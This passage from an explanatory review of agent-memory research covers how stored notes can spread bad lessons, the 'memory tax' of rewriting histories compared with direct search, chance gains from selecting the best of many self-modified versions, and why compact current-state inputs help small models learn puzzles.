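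Memory can also make results less predictable. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Across three benchmarks, the spread grew in 17 of 24 comparisons. But the effect depends on the model. On WebArena, with tasks in the usual order and in one random order, ReasoningBank increased the spread in 8 of 12 comparisons with GPT-5-mini, 7 with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. We would expect about 6 of 12 by chance.

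A more flexible kind of memory also failed to help. A separate agent reviewed each finished task and could edit a folder of notes, skills and instructions. With this memory, the success rate on a set of office tasks fell from 24.5% to 22.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% for GPT-5.4-mini.

### How a bad note spreads

Ye and colleagues read some of ReasoningBank's notes to find out what went wrong. One task asked whether an agent could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to a university in under an hour. The route planner didn't load, so the agent took the coordinates of both places from the page, calculated the straight-line distance, multiplied it by 1.3 and guessed a driving speed. The agent correctly answered yes, and ReasoningBank stored the method as a reliable fallback.

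Later agents retrieved the note and estimated distances instead of using the route planner. The earlier the note appeared in a run, the more often agents used it. This is the same kind of lock-in as in a Pólya urn, because each estimate that happens to give the right answer can produce another note in favour of estimating. On the map tasks, ReasoningBank averaged 48.6%, compared with 53.2% without memory, and its three runs differed by up to 8.3 points.

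Other notes gave bad advice because the model that wrote them lacked information about the agent's situation. It didn't know that the agent could use only a web browser, so it often recommended sending commands directly to a site's API. It also advised asking the user for confirmation, but no user was there to reply, so an agent that asked could wait until its time ran out.

Faulty tests also produced faulty lessons. In one task, the right answer was that the user had spent nothing on a certain day. The agent answered "$0.00", but the test accepted only "0" and marked the answer wrong. The lesson noted for later agents was to look for purchases under other accounts.

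As a remedy, Ye and colleagues also gave the note-writing model the marking criteria, any error messages from the website, and an instruction to avoid advice the agent couldn't follow. ReasoningBank's score rose by 2.9 points in the first random order and 1.1 in the second. By their calculation, this recovered 31% of the loss. If the loss is measured against the agent without memory, the recovery is about 44%, and the agent still scores about 2.5 points lower than it would with no notes. Marking criteria are also rarely available outside a benchmark.

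They conclude that a note is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. In the experiments where inherited records helped coding agents, the records included the measured effect of each change, while ReasoningBank can keep a note because of a single lucky success. A system could test a doubtful note by repeating a few tasks with and without it.

### The memory tax

A memory can also become less useful because a system rewrites what it stores. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems with a simple method that keeps the original history. The simple method cuts the text into short passages and shows the model the ones that best match a question. The memory systems instead turn the history into summaries, lists of facts or networks of linked notes before any question arrives.

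Suppose both methods answer the same questions. The memory benefit $b$ is the share that the memory system gets right and direct search gets wrong. The memory tax $t$ is the share that direct search gets right and the memory system gets wrong. The difference between their accuracies is the memory's net value:

$$\text{accuracy with memory} - \text{accuracy with direct search} = b - t.$$

Direct search correctly answered 388 of 500 questions about long chat histories, while a system called SimpleMem answered 368, a score 4 percentage points lower. SimpleMem got 60 questions (12%) wrong that direct search got right, but it also correctly answered 40 (8%) that direct search missed.

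He and colleagues compared memory systems with direct search on three benchmarks of conversations and changing records, using three language models. The memory systems beat direct search in only 22 of 99 comparisons, and in only nine when the model could also request a second search. The memory systems could retrieve at least as large a share of their stored material as direct search did, so a narrower search doesn't explain the result.

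The history can be useful even when the net value is negative. On the chat questions, the same model scored 9% without any history and 77.6% with direct search. Direct search is also a kind of memory, so the negative net value counts only against processing the record.

The questions also favour direct search. Many are about a single fact that someone mentioned once, and searching for the two rarest words in the question was enough to score over 50% on some benchmarks. A summary is more useful when the answer requires combining many events, as finding a recurring weakness in a program might.

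### Details that disappear or become hard to find

Forgetting accounts for part of the drop in performance. In one conversation, a user mentioned that 500 points at a supermarket earned a $5 discount. A system that splits conversations into short facts stored the 500 points but dropped the $5, so no search of its memory could recover the right figure. It later gave the discount as $1.

To measure such losses, He and colleagues had people compare 500 pieces of the original histories with what the systems stored. Memory-R2, a system trained to manage its own notes, fully preserved 72.6% of the pieces. It lost some of the information in 14.8%, most of it in 6.0%, and had no corresponding note for 6.6%.

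Repeated rewriting could make this much worse. If each rewrite of a notebook lost 5% of the details at random, only about 36% would be left after 20 rewrites. A complete log avoids this loss because the system adds new entries without changing old ones. This is one reason to keep a log even if an agent normally reads only short notes.

Even a memory system that preserves nearly all the information can do worse than direct search. MemoryOS fully preserved 98.4% of the sampled pieces, but it scored 73.4% on the chat questions with the same model as above, about four points below direct search. He and colleagues found that memory systems often split the evidence between several notes, buried it in unrelated text or changed the wording, which made a search less likely to find it.

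A memory may also suit one model better than another. In experiments by He and colleagues, one model wrote the notes and another answered from them. In many memory systems, switching to a weaker answering model lowered accuracy more than it did with direct search. A system that replaces its language model would therefore need to check that the new model can use the old notes.

The best remedy tested was to search the original history as well as the notes and rank the results together. SimpleMem's accuracy on the chat questions rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, and its tax fell from 12.0% to 5.2%. Two other systems gained 3 and 5 points. A second remedy stored past questions along with the evidence that had answered them. On a benchmark about users' preferences, this added 0.1 to 3.6 points. The stored record helps a system search its own memory, which is a small example of a system improving how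 it improves.

### Experience from earlier tasks

A self-improving system would store something closer to records of earlier work than to chat histories. He and colleagues therefore let agents collect experience on practice tasks, froze the memory and tested it on new tasks. They compared four memory methods with an agent that had no memory and with one that read two complete attempts at similar past tasks. All the agents used a small model with 4 billion parameters. The scores are percentages.

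| Tasks | No memory | Two past attempts | ReasoningBank | Memp | G-Memory | SkillPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in text | 52.2 | 73.1 | 62.7 | 76.1 | 73.9 | 47.0 |
| Online shopping | 45.9 | 38.4 | 34.3 | 44.5 | 39.5 | 42.5 |
| Using real websites | 48.5 | 45.3 | 49.9 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| Programming | 16.9 | 21.6 | 14.9 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 11.5 |
| Everyday apps | 12.5 | 22.6 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 22.6 | 10.7 |
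| Customer service | 61.0 | 69.0 | 51.0 | 62.0 | 78.0 | 55.0 |

Every kind of memory tested made the agent worse on the shopping tasks. SkillPro, which keeps revising a collection of skills, scored below the agent without memory on all six benchmarks. But Memp, which turns past attempts into step-by-step procedures, raised the score on the household tasks by almost 24 points.

Having the agent read two unprocessed past attempts helped on four benchmarks and hurt on two. G-Memory, which gives the agent general lessons as well as shortened past attempts, did at least as well as the unprocessed attempts on five of the six. Processing past attempts can therefore help, but neither method was better on every benchmark.

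The memories also made the agent process more text. On the household tasks, it processed about 76,000 tokens (pieces of words) per task without memory. With two past attempts it processed 235,000, even though it needed fewer steps, and with SkillPro it processed 1.2 million. These figures include each task's share of the tokens used to build the memory.

### A memory for the improver

In the experiments so far, the memory belonged to the agent that does the tasks. A memory in the improver might matter more for recursive self-improvement, because it could affect every later change. Hu (2026), in *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, tested this idea with Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), in which the agent reads a playbook of advice that a prompt optimizer updates from the agent's experience.

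Hu gave the optimizer its own persistent state so that it could learn to write better advice from one round of tasks to the next. Hu tested two versions, one of which also built up this state beforehand by retrying tasks. Neither reliably outperformed the corresponding version of ACE on AppWorld, the set of everyday app tasks in the table above. With a smaller model, the optimizer with a persistent state wrote a much longer playbook and the agent did worse. Hu suggests that unpruned advice may do harm.

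AppWorld may be a poor test of whether an improver's memory helps. Its tasks are related and reuse the same apps, so the agent's playbook can already hold most of what is worth remembering. An improver's memory would add more when the tasks change and advice about the old ones no longer applies. The transferred improvers in the Hyperagents experiment did well after such a change, but that experiment didn't test their memory separately.

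ACE didn't consistently beat an agent that never adapted on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark. To look for reasons, Hu examined 74 tasks chosen because agents often failed them. Hu found problems with the benchmark in all 74, and identifiable mistakes by the agent in only 35. Because of how the tasks were chosen, these counts don't show how common faults are in the whole benchmark. But if a failure comes from a faulty test, an improver that responds to it may change something that already worked.

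Hu's best suggestion for improvers is therefore to find out why an attempt failed before recording a lesson from it. A record could mark a failure as the agent's mistake, a fault in the test or unexplained, and the improver could then ignore the failures marked as test faults.

### Retries and lucky scores

A memory that raises the score may still be a poor use of computation if retrying without memory raises it more. On WebArena, the agent without memory completed 54.8% of tasks on average, but 65.4% at least once in three independent runs. Three attempts therefore add 10.6 points, while ReasoningBank adds 1.5 in the most favourable order.

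The methods in this comparison don't use equal resources. An agent that stopped after its first success would need 1.8 to 1.9 attempts per task, while Ye and colleagues expected the memory to add little to the resources needed for one attempt. The agent would also have to know when it had succeeded, although the memory methods in this experiment received that information too. Some tasks also allow only one attempt, because an agent can't undo an action such as sending the wrong email.

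On the household tasks, memory roughly tripled the number of tokens, so a fair comparison would give the agent without memory about three attempts. We can't tell from the single-attempt scores whether it would then solve more tasks than Memp, which solved 76.1%. If all the tasks were equally hard, an agent with a 52.2% success rate per attempt would succeed at least once in three attempts 89% of the time. But tasks usually differ in difficulty, which lowers that figure. The same calculation for WebArena predicts 91%, but the real figure was 65.4%, because the agent fails some tasks almost every time.

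The same question applies to systems that modify their own code. A system that produces many versions and reports the best score gets some of its improvement from luck, and we can estimate how much from the WebArena runs. If an agent completes a task with probability $p$, the chance that three attempts give mixed results is

$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p).$$

The agent completed 43.3% of tasks in all three runs and 65.4% in at least one, so 22.1% had mixed results. The average of $p(1-p)$ is therefore about 0.074. With 60 tasks of this kind, the score of an unchanged agent has a standard deviation of

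$$\sqrt{\frac{0.074}{60}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Several archive experiments used about 60 tasks, and one of them made 24 modifications. If we tested 24 identical copies of the agent on that many tasks, the best would score about 7 points above the average by chance. Gains of a few points on the tasks used for selection therefore don't necessarily mean that any modification helped.

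A final test on new tasks corrects for this by removing the advantage of a lucky score. Another way to correct for it is to run a control that uses the same budget to make independent changes to the original program, then picks the best in the same way. Comparing the system with this control shows how much it gained by building on earlier versions or reading their records. LabBook's comparison came close to this control, and memory and accumulated work combined beat independent attempts.

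### The current state instead of the full history

Some systems do better when they are designed to discard most of their history. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained two small language models to solve puzzles one move at a time. They used Sudoku, Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, and Futoshiki, a number puzzle with greater-than signs between some squares.

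The experiment compared three versions of each model, trained with different inputs. The first received the starting board and the moves so far, the second only the current board, and the third the current board and every earlier board and move. The models first learned briefly from examples, then by trial and error, with a reward only for solving the puzzle. During the final test, a separate model worked out the new board after each move. The table shows the average percentage of attempts that solved the puzzle.

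| Model and input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, starting board and moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, all boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, starting board and moves | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, all boards and moves | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, current board only | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |

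The first version could in principle work out the current board from the starting board and the moves, but it had to do so before every move. For Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, adding the boards to the history raised the score by 55 points. Removing everything except the current board added another 19, because the model no longer had to read history it didn't need.

A smaller example shows why extra history slows learning. A lock has ten positions, and at each one, one of two moves leads to the next position and the other leads back to the start. A network that received the current position had to learn only ten responses, and did so within 30,000 steps. A network that received all its past moves still hadn't opened the lock after 800,000 steps. Many different histories lead to the same position, and the second network had to learn separately that the same move is right after each of them.

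Yuan and Xie also prove bounds on how far a trained model can fall short of the best one. When the model uses the full list of moves, training may have to cover a number of histories that grows exponentially with the length of the puzzle. When it uses the current state instead, training has to cover only the possible states, but errors in working out the state add a term to the bound that grows with the cube of the number of moves. A compact state therefore helps only if it is accurate enough.

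The experiment may exaggerate the difference for models that can reason in writing. Yuan and Xie allowed the models to output only the next move, because a model that reasons step by step often works out the future boards for itself. The difference also depended on how the models were trained. When Yuan and Xie replaced the single final reward with exact feedback on every move and left out the learning from examples, Qwen3-4B's gap on Futoshiki shrank from 75 points to 10, with 54.8% of puzzles solved from the moves and 64.8% from the board.

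These results concern moves within one task, not generations of a self-improving system. In a puzzle, the current board is enough to choose the next move, so the earlier history can be discarded. But a program doesn't show which changes have already failed, so the closest equivalent of the board is an augmented state, meaning the program together with a short, accurate record of past attempts.

The puzzle experiments favour keeping a compact state, and the memory-tax experiments favour keeping the original text. These findings are compatible because the rules of a puzzle determine exactly which information will matter later, while in a long conversation nobody knows in advance whether the next question will be about the $5 discount. A self-improving system falls between these cases. It can predict that it will need the current program and recent test results, but it may also need an old error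 message that seemed unimportant at the time. Short notes with a searchable log, as in LabBook, would cover both needs.

How short the summary should be may depend on the model. On the chat questions, He and colleagues' smallest model scored 58.6% when it read the whole history and 70.2% with direct search. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.0% with the whole history and 82.0% with direct search. On their benchmark of changing records, Luna scored 39.7% with the whole history, higher than with direct search or any of the 11 memory systems.
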